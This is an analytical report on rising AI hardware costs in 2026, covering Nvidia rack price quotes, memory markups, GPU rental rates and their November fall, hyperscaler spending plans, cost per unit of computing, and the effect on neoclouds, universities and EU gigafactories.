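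Buyers could try to avoid such a markup by supplying the modules themselves. Morgan Stanley estimated that a VR200 would then cost about $6.7 million instead of $7.8 million. The rest of the rack costs $5.8 million, which leaves about $0.9 million for memory, or $16 per GB. That is about 50% more than the bank assumed Nvidia pays, but less than half of what Nvidia would charge. A hyperscaler would also have to find the memory during a shortage in which even Nvidia expected to get only 60% of what it needed.

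## Quoted and observed prices of racks, cloud rental and other chips

Asking prices and prices paid can be used to check the analysts' models. The check is weak for racks, because the public figures are quotes, expectations and estimates, not invoiced prices. Cloud GPU rents are better documented. They rose steeply in 2026, mostly for reasons other than hardware costs.

### Rack quotes

In spring 2026, a source with knowledge of the matter gave Tom's Hardware price ranges for all three racks. That summer, *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏* (潘), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, put the price of a GB300 rack at about $5 million, or $70,000 for each of its 72 chip systems. An executive who was buying VR200 racks expected to pay about $7 million each. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026), also from that summer, reported analysts' estimates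 rather than quoted prices.

| Date | GB200 | GB300 | VR200 | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | $2.8–3.4 million | $6–6.5 million | $5–7 million | Quotes from one unnamed source |
| Summer 2026 | | About $5 million | About $7 million | Asking price (GB300), buyer's expectation (VR200) |
| July 2026 | | About $4 million | $6–9 million | Analysts' estimates |

The spring figure for the GB300 looks too high. It is about twice the price of a GB200 and in the middle of the range for the VR200, a newer, faster machine. The GB300 has about 6,900 GB more HBM than the GB200, but at $15 per GB that memory costs $104,000. Even if Nvidia charged four times its cost, the extra memory would add only about $415,000 to the price, far less than the $3 million difference between the two machines.

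The source may have meant a different configuration. Tom's Hardware describes the $6–6.5 million rack as one for inference (running finished models) and the GB200 as one for training, and an inference rack could contain far more flash storage. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $4 million for a GB300 plus $1 million of flash comes to $5 million, which matches the summer price. A full warranty or a reseller's margin might account for some of the rest. The source may also have been wrong.

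The spring quote is a bad starting point for measuring price changes. Compared with the summer figure, it would mean that the GB300 became at least $1 million cheaper in a few months, when buyers said racks were getting more expensive. The VR200 figures don't show a clear trend either. The $7 million that the executive expected to pay was at the top of the spring range, and summaries of The Information's August report also give $7 million as the price before the rise to $8 million.

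A more recent price comes from China, where American export rules restrict the sale of Nvidia's best chips. The headline of Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gives the black-market price of a "B300 rack" as $2.8 million in November. That is less than a GB300 costs legally, so the "rack" is probably a smaller machine. Many B300 servers hold eight GPUs. If this one does, the buyer pays $350,000 per GPU, five times the $70,000 in the summer figures. This premium comes from scarcity and legal risk, so the price doesn't indicate what hyperscalers will pay.

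### How fast rack prices moved

An executive at a GPU cloud company told The Information in the summer that prices for the racks it bought had recently risen 2–3% a week. But an executive at a competitor said GB300 prices were stabilizing, rising about 1% a month.

A price rising 2–3% a week goes up 15% in five to seven weeks, while one rising 1% a month takes 14 months. The two companies may have bought different racks or used different suppliers, and an Nvidia spokesperson told The Information that prices can vary between server providers. The faster rate can't have lasted long, because it would have raised the price of a $5 million rack to $6.5–7.3 million in 13 weeks.

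Someone who sells Nvidia servers to cloud companies said some component costs could move by as much as 40% in a week, and that sellers could hold a price only for a very short time. This is consistent with rack prices moving more slowly, because a 40% rise in a part that makes up 5% of the price adds only 2%. The seller said memory had the largest effect, but also mentioned TSMC's wafers, packaging, networking and cooling.

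The competitor's executive blamed the flash drives in the GB300 for most of the volatility. He said a rack cost 10–15% more than normal, which is roughly $450,000 to $650,000 of the current $5 million price. If he is right, flash had already raised rack prices some months earlier by nearly as much as the August notices would. But TrendForce expects flash prices to stay flat or fall slightly in early 2027, so flash is unlikely to explain a further 15% increase.

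Given these accounts, the date of the builders' starting price matters more. A customer who bought at the normal price and now faces a 15% increase on top of a 10–15% premium will pay 27–32% more in total. If the builders measured their increase from the normal price, most of it had already happened by the summer.

### What it costs to rent a GPU

Most companies that use Nvidia's GPUs rent them by the hour. They can rent from a hyperscaler or from a neocloud, which is a smaller cloud company that specializes in GPUs. On-demand customers can stop at any time, but customers who commit for months or years usually pay a lower rate.

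Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, raised some of its prices by about 20% from 1 July 2026. The Next Web describes this as an increase in "GPU prices", but according to 潘 it applied to EC2 Capacity Blocks, which let a customer reserve GPUs for a set period in the future. 潘 attributes this and other cloud companies' price increases to more expensive servers and components, but does not quote Amazon. Amazon's increase came seven weeks before the server notices and at least six months before the new server prices, so the costs 潘 refers to are those of spring and early summer.

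The neocloud Nebius increased its on-demand prices by an average of 29% from June, then announced a further rise from 1 October for selected Nvidia chips, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. 赵's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* gives the new rates from a screenshot that circulated on X. The B300 cost about $6.10 an hour before the first increase, $7.85 after it and $9.50 after the second, so its list price rose by 56% in about four months.

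List prices can be well above what customers pay. In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions put the H100, a GPU from 2022, at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, or 29% more (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Part of that gap may come from differences in rental length or included services.

The table gives rents in dollars per GPU-hour. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the B200 and B300 are Blackwell GPUs.

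| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 3.85 | 4.50 | 7.15 | 7.85 | Nebius list price |
| 7 September | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 | | Ornn index |
| From 1 October | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 | Nebius list price |
| Mid-October | 2.74 | | | | Transaction index |
| 12–18 October | 3.53 | | | | Median advertised rate |
| Late November | | 6.53 | 9.52 | 10.85 | Market rate (H200), implied prices (B200, B300) |

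*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports the September index, which comes from Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the Blackwell prices for late November. If the two measures are comparable, the rent for a B200 rose about 41% in under three months.

GPU rental price indexes may not be fully comparable, because each provider has its own method. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April, introduced an index of one-year H100 contracts based on a survey of neoclouds and their customers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes another index, which uses posted prices and, for the H100 only, survey data. This index rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step, which keeps out errors but could also delay a genuine jump.

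The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* points out that two companies can pay very different rates for the same capacity without finding out. The exchange operator CME Group planned to launch futures on H100 and B200 rental prices on 5 October, subject to regulatory review, to give the market a public reference price.

### The November fall in rents

Rents fell for every chip in 2025. Carmen Li, chief executive of the price data firm Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that by July 2026, on-demand rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had each risen 15–20% since January. Rents rose faster in the autumn, then fell partway back.

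The clearest cut came from SpaceX, which rents out GPUs in its AI data centres. In late November, it lowered its rates for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 to $10–12 an hour, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post. Big customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about that much, so the cut removed a premium that only smaller customers had paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is now offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

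The decline extended beyond SpaceX. By the end of November, Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, while the H200 had fallen 16% and the B200 about 9% since early November. SemiAnalysis told clients it was seeing early signs of a broader cooldown, and The Information ran an article titled *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. But the rent for a B200 was still 48% higher than in late August, and it rose 4.7% in the last full week of November.

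Long commitments are also still common. In *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026), Aran Khanna of Archera, a cloud cost management company, says AI is forcing customers to commit to GPUs for several years. This could mean that capacity is still scarce, but a cloud company that expects rents to fall also has reason to ask for a long contract.

### Hardware cost or scarcity

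The rent for an H100 rose 22% in the month to 7 September, from $2.69 to $3.28. Hardware costs don't explain the rise, because more expensive memory doesn't change what a cloud company paid for a GPU years ago. 정 attributes it to companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin GPUs and rented older ones instead.

Higher prices for new racks indirectly make existing H100s more valuable by increasing demand for them, just as used cars become more expensive when new ones do. This could explain a gradual rise in rents for old GPUs over 2026, but a 22% rise in one month is too fast for this effect to explain.

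潘 also blames higher server costs for Nebius's first increase, but the company attributed it to strong demand. An investor's post on X, cited by 赵, says Nebius then auctioned some scarce Blackwell capacity and customers paid 15–20% more than its previous highest price. Auction prices depend on what customers are willing to pay, whatever the hardware cost. The second increase, of about 20%, was close to the auction premium.

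Rents are also far higher than costs. Ibarra and colleagues estimated that owning and running a GB300 GPU costs $2.36 an hour, about a quarter of the $9.50 Nebius charges for a B300. Even if all of that cost rose by 15%, including electricity and buildings, the increase would be 35 cents an hour, or less than 4% of the rent.

Rents on long contracts are much closer to cost. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what data-centre operators earn per megawatt of capacity each year:

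- about $40 million on CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months
- over $20 million on recent three-year contracts at IREN, another operator
- $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts

The cost of building the capacity, spread over five years, is $8.6–11.4 million a year. An operator with a five-year contract at the low end of the range may therefore earn little more than it spent on construction and equipment. Some of the five-year contracts may also have been priced before the worst of the shortage.

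At 130 kW per rack, a megawatt can run about 550 GB300 GPUs if nothing else draws power. On that basis, $40 million a year per megawatt is about $8.25 per GPU-hour, while the five-year contracts work out to $2.00–3.90. Hourly customers thus pay mainly for immediate access to a GPU. Five-year customers pay closer to the cost of the machine, so a 15% increase in server prices is more likely to raise the price of new long contracts than hourly rents.

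The November decline in rents also supports scarcity as the explanation. Rents for the B300 fell by about 25% even though contract prices for conventional DRAM were still rising, by 10–15% that quarter according to TrendForce. Parekh points to new American rules that block Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which could free capacity for other customers. Supply is also growing. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

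High rents help explain how Nvidia and the builders could raise prices. A cloud company that can rent out a GPU for four times what it costs to run will still buy the rack at 15% more. This supports the view that the August increase partly reflects what buyers will pay, as well as what memory costs. Rents were still rising when the notices went out, but if the November decline continues, sellers will have less room for a markup in 2027.

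### Graphics cards and other hardware

Nvidia also raised the prices of its graphics cards for gaming PCs in August 2026. A Tom's Hardware survey, which Fortune links to, compared the median prices of GeForce RTX 50 cards listed on the American retail site Newegg between June and August. Increases ranged from zero to 39%. The RTX 5070 went up 36% and the RTX 5060 went up 27%.

These are asking prices, not completed sales. A median can also rise when cheaper listings sell out, even if no shop changes a price. But an increase of more than a quarter is too large to dismiss, and The Next Web reported that AMD raised its gaming card prices within days of Nvidia.

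The cards allow a rough test of whether memory is responsible for the increases, because they come from one company and one generation but have different amounts of memory. At launch, the RTX 5070 cost $549 and had 12 GB, while the RTX 5060 cost $299 and had 8 GB. Based on those launch prices, the increases are about $198 for the 5070 and $81 for the 5060, or about $16.50 and $10 per GB. If shops had passed on only the higher cost of memory, the two per-GB figures should be about the same.

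The difference suggests that something besides memory affected the prices, such as demand for particular models or a larger markup on the more expensive card. The test is imprecise because it uses launch prices in place of June prices. The card whose price did not change is harder to explain by memory alone, since it contains memory too, but shops may have had old stock or raised its price before June.

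Apple and Qualcomm have also said they had to charge more. Fortune attributes their increases to chip shortages, and The Next Web to the cost of components. Neither article gives the size of the increases. Apple's computers and phones contain both DRAM and flash, so expensive memory is an obvious reason. It is a less obvious reason for Qualcomm, which mainly sells phone processors, because phone makers usually buy the memory separately. The cost of making the processors may matter more.

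AI racks, gaming cards and Apple's products all rose in price in the same year, which makes it very likely that memory is a common cause. Few customers choose between a VR200 and a laptop, so a surge in demand for one would not directly raise the price of the other. The products use different kinds of memory, but the same three companies make most of it and can move production from one kind to another.

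This pattern can't show how much of the increase in server prices comes from memory, because other factors could also raise the prices of all these products. TSMC makes the main processors for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, so higher TSMC wafer prices would affect them all. A widely reported shortage also makes it easier for any seller to add a markup, since customers already expect to pay more.

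Ordinary servers from companies such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro would make a better comparison. They contain a lot of DRAM but don't need an Nvidia GPU, so an increase in their prices could not come from Nvidia's margin. The 16–27% rise in DRAM prices that TrendForce's forecasts imply by early 2027 would add $480 to $810, or 5–8%, to the cost of the earlier example, a $10,000 server with $3,000 of memory. If such servers went up by about that much while Nvidia's went up by over 15%, the gap could reflect more expensive HBM or a larger markup. Because large customers negotiate discounts, the comparison would need the prices that the same customers paid for the same configurations before and after the increase, rather than list prices.

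## Projected costs for data-centre builders and AI companies

If the price increases in the August notices take effect, each gigawatt of new Vera Rubin capacity will cost about $5 billion more to build, roughly a tenth of the price of the whole site. The largest cloud companies can probably pay that, and nothing in their latest results suggests that they will buy fewer servers because of it. Universities, small cloud companies and publicly funded projects are less able to pay. These are all projections, because no rack has yet shipped at the new prices.

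### The $5 billion estimate

The Information based its estimate of at least $5 billion more per gigawatt on August's system prices, according to Le Fil IA. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes More Than 15% Price Hikes for Vera Rubin* (2026) attributes the same figure to the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which was citing The Information, so there is only one estimate.

A 17% increase on a $7 million rack is $1.19 million, so $5 billion would cover the increase on about 4,200 racks. If those racks share a gigawatt, each gets 238 kW. A VR200 rack draws 180–220 kW, which leaves 18–58 kW per rack for storage, cooling, the network between racks and power-conversion losses. The low end of that range looks too small to meet those needs across a whole site. The $5 billion estimate is most plausible if the racks run below full power or if the gigawatt counts only the computing equipment.

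Operators can choose how much power their racks use. Chu and colleagues describe two default settings, which limit each Rubin GPU to 1,800 or 2,300 watts. The higher setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but its speed by much less, and several hyperscalers and AI labs have chosen to run their GPUs at lower power. Operators can then fit more racks per gigawatt, but they pay the price increase on every rack.

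In June, Foxconn chairman Young Liu put the cost of a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site at up to $47 billion, including 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, as Mujtaba reported in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The table shows how the cost changes with the number of racks.

| Power per rack | Racks per gigawatt | Extra cost at $1.19 million each |
|---|---|---|
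| 180 kW (low-power rack, no overheads) | 5,556 | $6.6 billion |
| 220 kW (full-power rack, no overheads) | 4,545 | $5.4 billion |
| 238 kW (implied by The Information's estimate) | 4,202 | $5.0 billion |
| 281 kW (implied by Liu's rack count) | 3,557 | $4.2 billion |

Liu's rack count gives less than The Information's minimum of $5 billion, but a 17% increase on his higher rack price would add $1.55 million per rack, or $5.5 billion for the site. So $5 billion is a reasonable round figure. The Information's "at least" makes more sense if the prices of Nvidia's other equipment rise too. Kress said Nvidia could earn $40 billion per gigawatt, and 17% of that would be $6.8 billion. But the notices were about servers, and there is no evidence that networking prices will rise by as much.

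Racks account for $32.4 billion, or 69%, of Liu's $47 billion total, and an extra $5 billion would raise that total by 11%. His rack price may already include some of the increase, since it matches Bernstein's estimate for a rack with 2027 HBM prices. If racks cost $7 million each and everything else stayed the same, the site would cost $39.5 billion. A 17% increase in the rack price would then add $4.2 billion, also 11%.

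Liu expected the site's electricity to cost $1.3 billion a year. An extra $5 billion for hardware, spread over four years, comes to $1.25 billion a year, almost as much as the electricity bill.

AI companies that rent GPUs from cloud companies would pay the increase indirectly. An extra $1.19 million per rack is about $16,500 per GPU, or 38 cents an hour over a five-year life. A cloud company that passed on only this extra cost would raise its hourly price by 38 cents, which is about 11% of the $3.57 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimated in July for owning and running a Rubin GPU.

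Existing contracts may delay this. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion, or nearly $7 billion a year, on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much it uses, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). If the contract fixes the rates, Microsoft will bear the cost of more expensive servers, but if the rates can rise, Anthropic will get less computing for the same money.

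### Spending plans

The four largest American cloud companies were already planning to spend more before the notices went out. The table gives their 2026 capital spending plans. The August figures come from 金融界's *摩根士丹利发声，超大规模云厂商资本开支未放缓，2027年增幅预计达29%* (2026), a machine-written summary of Morgan Stanley research, and the October figures come from Herrera.

| Company | Earlier guidance | August guidance | October guidance |
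|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | |
| Google | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | |
| Microsoft | $190 billion | $190 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | Up to $145 billion |

The August figures add up to $735–760 billion, consistent with the $745 billion that Morales (2026) reported in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. In October, Herrera put the total at over $700 billion.

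Microsoft's figure seems to have fallen by $20 billion, although the two numbers may cover different 12-month periods. The company spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, blamed the shortfall on other companies' delays in delivering capacity. She did not blame prices, and said demand still exceeded supply.

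Hood has named component prices as a reason Microsoft is spending more. On the July call, she said the $41 billion the company spent in the June quarter included "the impact from higher component pricing" (Microsoft, 2026). In October, she said the total for the September quarter included higher memory and storage costs (陆, 2026). She did not say in either case how much of the spending came from higher prices and how much from buying more.

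Short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, made up about two-thirds of Microsoft's spending in the June quarter and three-quarters in the September quarter. Spending on them therefore rose from about $27 billion to $34 billion, or 24%, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell from about $14 billion to $11 billion. Conventional DRAM prices rose 13–18% in the September quarter, and memory is only part of a server, so Microsoft was probably buying more or better equipment as well as paying more for it.

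Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said memory prices had made PCs more expensive and so reduced sales, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Revenue from devices and Windows licences fell 22%, though 陆 also mentions high inventories and an unusually strong quarter a year earlier, when Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10.

Analysts' projections for 2027 spending vary widely. In August, Morgan Stanley said the market expected cloud companies worldwide to spend $1.2 trillion, but that the total could reach $1.4 trillion. In October, TrendForce forecast that nine American and Chinese companies would spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60% two months after the server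 notices.

Some of that growth is inflation. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce projects AI server revenue of almost $920 billion in 2027, partly because component costs are making racks more expensive. A 15% price increase on all of those servers would account for $120 billion of that revenue, equal to about a fifth of the nine companies' extra spending in 2027. This is an upper estimate, because many AI servers don't use Nvidia chips and companies other than these nine will buy some of the servers. Liu's figures give a similar result. Mujtaba reports a forecast that the world will need 18 gigawatts of new capacity a year until 2030, and an increase of $5 billion per gigawatt would come to $90 billion a year.

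Rack estimates are another reason to doubt TrendForce's forecast that memory will make up 68% of this spending. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) attributes that share to both higher prices and larger orders. Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million per rack includes $3.2 million for memory and storage. At that rate, memory and storage for Liu's 3,557 racks would come to $11.4 billion, or 24% of the cost of the site. Including ordinary servers and separate storage systems would raise the share, but probably not to 68%.

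### Paying for it

Meta has less cash to spare than Microsoft. Its capital spending nearly doubled in a year, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), and Herrera reports that Meta's quarterly free cash flow (the cash left after expenses and investment) turned negative. Meta plans to raise money by issuing a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). AI is only part of the problem, because Meta also agreed to an $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all US states.

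Microsoft's operations brought in $55.4 billion of cash in the June quarter. It paid $35.8 billion for property and equipment, which left free cash flow of $19.6 billion. A 15% increase in the price of all the short-lived assets it bought in the September quarter would cost about $5 billion, or a quarter of the June quarter's free cash flow. The real effect should be smaller, since many of those assets don't contain Nvidia chips. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expects free cash flow to stay positive for fiscal 2027 as a whole, which ends in June.

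Companies that borrow to buy GPUs will need larger loans before they earn anything from the machines. Tightening capital markets were among the problems already complicating data-centre plans by August, according to Ford and King's story in Fortune.

### Cost per unit of computing

A more expensive rack can still lower the cost of each computation if it is fast enough. Chu and colleagues estimate that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200's GPU in the 4-bit and 8-bit number formats, FP4 and FP8, but only 1.6 times as fast in the more precise 16-bit format, FP16. Nvidia expects most AI work to move to the smaller formats.

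The relative cost of an operation is the ratio of the prices divided by the ratio of the speeds. The source who spoke to Tom's Hardware quoted $2.8–3.4 million for a GB200, so an $8 million VR200 would cost 2.35 to 2.86 times as much. Dividing by the low-precision speed ratio of 3.5 gives 0.67 to 0.82, a saving of 18–33% per operation. Dividing by the FP16 speed ratio of 1.6 gives 1.47 to 1.79, so each FP16 operation would cost 47–79% more. The table repeats the calculation for other prices.

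| VR200 price | GB200 price | Cost per FP4 or FP8 operation | Cost per FP16 operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | $2.8–3.4 million | 29–41% less | 29–56% more |
| $8 million | $2.8–3.4 million | 18–33% less | 47–79% more |
| $9.1 million | $2.8–3.4 million | 7–24% less | 67–103% more |
| $8 million | $3.2–3.9 million (15% higher) | 29–42% less | 28–55% more |

Rubin's 3.5-fold increase in FP4 and FP8 speed follows from the chip's design. Rubin has 224 processing blocks instead of 160, runs them 25% faster, and handles twice as many FP4 or FP8 numbers in each step (1.4 × 1.25 × 2 = 3.5). FP16 doesn't get that doubling, so the same arithmetic gives a 1.75-fold increase, slightly more than the 1.6 that Chu and colleagues report. With a 1.75-fold increase, an FP16 operation on an $8 million VR200 would cost 34–63% more.

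Nvidia also advertises a fivefold gain in FP4 for running models. Rubin can reach it only by skipping calculations that involve zeros, so the real gain depends on how many zeros the data contains. Chu and colleagues say many engineers doubt that this technique will work well.

The prices are less reliable than the speeds. The GB200 quote comes from one unnamed source in spring 2026, while the VR200's $8 million is a rounded price for 2027. If the GB200 also goes up 15%, the VR200 compares better, as the last row shows. The $8 million is close to Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million, which Wccftech reported, but well below Liu's $9.1 million.

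Most buyers in 2027 will compare the VR200 with a GB300. The GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 in FP4, so the VR200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the GB300. If a GB300 costs $4–5 million, an $8 million VR200 costs 14–31% less per FP4 operation.

These figures assume that the GPUs are always calculating. Text generation depends more on memory speed, and at the speed Nvidia now lists, Rubin's HBM is only about 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell's. Per unit of memory speed, an $8 million VR200 costs between 2% less and 19% more than a GB200. At $7 million, it would have cost between 14% less and 4% more. The price increase could therefore cancel most or all of the saving for text generation.

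Tests of whole systems can give very different results. NVIDIA cites a benchmark in which CoreWeave ran the model DeepSeek-R1 and got ten times as much output per megawatt from Vera Rubin as from Grace Blackwell. A VR200 rack draws about 1.5 times as much power, so it would produce about 15 times as much output, and the hardware cost of generating text would fall by over 80% even if the rack cost $8 million. But the gain is far larger than faster chips and memory can explain. Better software probably contributed, and test conditions that suited the new rack may have too. This is also a single result for one model, from companies that sell or rent out the hardware.

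Rack prices also exclude the cost of the building. By the FP4 and FP8 specifications, 29 VR200 racks can do as much computing as 100 GB200 racks, and they need about 5.8 megawatts instead of 13. In Liu's breakdown, everything other than the racks costs $14.6 million per megawatt, so the smaller site would save about $105 million. The racks would cost $232 million instead of $280–340 million, so a buyer short of power or space could save as much on the site as on the servers.

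### Ways to limit the increase

Hyperscalers had committed nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory by August (Shilov, 2026). Google's share was $811 billion, about four times its capital budget for 2026. These commitments help a company get supply during a shortage, but they don't necessarily fix the price, as SK Hynix's North American customers found in the third quarter. A hyperscaler with its own memory contract can use it to lower the price of a VR200 only if Nvidia lets it supply the modules. A company that fixes a price for several years could overpay if memory gets cheaper in 2028.

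In-house chips avoid Nvidia's markup. By an earlier calculation, with a 15% price increase Nvidia would charge about $2.26 for each extra dollar of its own costs. A company that designs its own chip and buys the memory directly pays only the extra dollar, plus whatever its manufacturing partners add. Nadella said in July that the Maia 200, Microsoft's own chip, delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet. If he was comparing it with Nvidia systems, and their price rose 15% while Maia's cost stayed the same, the advantage would grow to about 50%.

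Maia's cost is unlikely to stay the same, however. Ford and King point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta also need memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for their own chips. Custom chips take years to develop, so only companies that already have a working design can use one to avoid the 2027 increase. Microsoft introduced the next version of Maia, Maia 300, in October. The Information has reported that Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to make a custom chip, but it would probably come too late to avoid the increase.

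In February, Chu and colleagues estimated the capital cost of a VR200 at $3.28 per GPU-hour over four years, compared with $2.86 for AMD's MI400 series. But AMD's Helios rack has about 110 TB of DRAM in addition to its HBM, twice as much as a VR200 with full memory. If DRAM went up by $5 per GB, parts would cost about $550,000 more for Helios and $276,000 more for the VR200. Partly for this reason, they expected AMD's customers to be more exposed. How the two racks' prices compare in 2027 will depend on Nvidia's markup over its costs. Microsoft plans to deploy both racks.

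Buying racks with less CPU memory could save more than switching supplier. Based on Morgan Stanley's estimate, halving the memory would cut the price of a VR200 rack by about $1.0 million, nearly as much as the $1.19 million increase. The saving across 4,200 racks would be $4.2 billion. Each rack would have less room to store paused conversations, so this works best for short, simple requests.

A buyer could also wait, but the site would earn nothing while it sat idle. At $3 per GPU-hour, within the range that five-year contracts imply for a GB300, a rack of 72 GPUs brings in about $1.9 million a year. Waiting a year to avoid a $1.19 million increase would therefore postpone more revenue than it saved. Waiting might not avoid the increase either, because TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising or level off until the end of 2027. It would make more sense to wait if GPU rents kept falling,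 as they did in November.

Faster installation could recover part of the increase. According to Kerravala, hyperscalers needed roughly one month to get Vera Rubin racks running, compared with about two for Grace Blackwell. At the same $3 rate, an extra month of operation is worth about $158,000 per rack, or 13% of the $1.19 million.

### Buyers with fewer options

Smaller cloud companies can't spread the cost of designing a chip over hundreds of thousands of units, and memory makers have little reason to offer them good terms during a shortage. They also can't customize Nvidia's racks as much. Chu and colleagues expect CoreWeave and other neoclouds to keep BlueField-4, which most hyperscalers will replace with a cheaper part or their own. Each BlueField-4 module has 128 GB of low-power DRAM, which is getting more expensive, and the 18 modules in a rack add 2.3 TB of it.

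These companies can try to charge their customers more. The Information reported that volatile server prices had made it harder for cloud providers to budget and led many to raise prices for AI developers. Nebius, which is tripling its Nvidia capacity in Finland according to The Next Web, has already raised its rates twice. A neocloud that has promised a customer a fixed rate for several years but hasn't yet bought the servers is in more trouble, because its costs can rise while its revenue stays the same.

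A university usually can't recover a price increase by charging anyone more. Suppose it has an $8 million grant to buy a $7 million rack and spend $1 million on installation. If the price of the rack rises to $8 million, the university has to find another $1 million, buy a smaller machine or rent GPUs at prices that have also risen. It may need only one rack, so it has almost no bargaining power. Public purchasing rules can also slow its response when a quote expires within days.

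The European Union's planned AI gigafactories are much larger but have a similar problem. According to The Next Web, the EU has committed around €20 billion to them and a French consortium has bid $10 billion for one site, both based on last year's hardware prices. If racks take 69% of the French budget, as in Liu's breakdown, the consortium would have $6.9 billion to spend on them. That would buy 986 racks at $7 million each, but only 857 if the price rose 15% to $8.05 million. The consortium would get 13% less computing power or need about $1 billion more. It may have allowed for some inflation, and it could choose other chips, but it would have to compete for those with companies that can approve a larger budget much faster.

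### Whether construction will slow

Hankyung argued that higher server prices could slow construction, and Le Fil IA suggested that some companies might revise their timetables or look for other suppliers. Ford and King expected the increase to complicate projects that already faced delays, labour shortages and local opposition. If a gigawatt costs 11% more, a company with a fixed budget can build about 10% less capacity.

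Others expect the largest buyers to pay whatever Nvidia asks. Zuhair argues in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Are the Costliest to Date* that these buyers fear falling behind more than the cost, and that demand keeps growing despite prices of up to $7 million a rack. Events since August mostly support this view. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to about 75%, TrendForce raised its forecast for cloud spending, and Hood still reported more demand than Microsoft could meet.

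When server prices rise, spending can grow faster than construction. If spending on servers grows by 60%, in line with TrendForce's forecast for total capital spending, and prices rise by 15%, buyers get 39% more equipment. If spending grows by 29%, the lower projection that 金融界 attributes to Morgan Stanley, they get only 12% more. In the second case, higher prices would account for more than half of the increase in spending.

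Supply is likely to matter more than price in 2027. As long as the shortage that Kress described lasts, a rack that one company can't afford will go to another, so the higher price will have a larger effect on which companies build than on how much is built in total. In the autumn, North American cloud companies similarly bought the DRAM that Chinese firms had given up.

The November fall in GPU rents is the best reason to doubt this. If customers stop competing for every available rack, some projects that made sense at $7 million will not make sense at $8 million. Those that depend on borrowed money or fixed public budgets would probably shrink first. Delays could also raise their costs, because a site that is not ready for servers until spring may miss the old prices.
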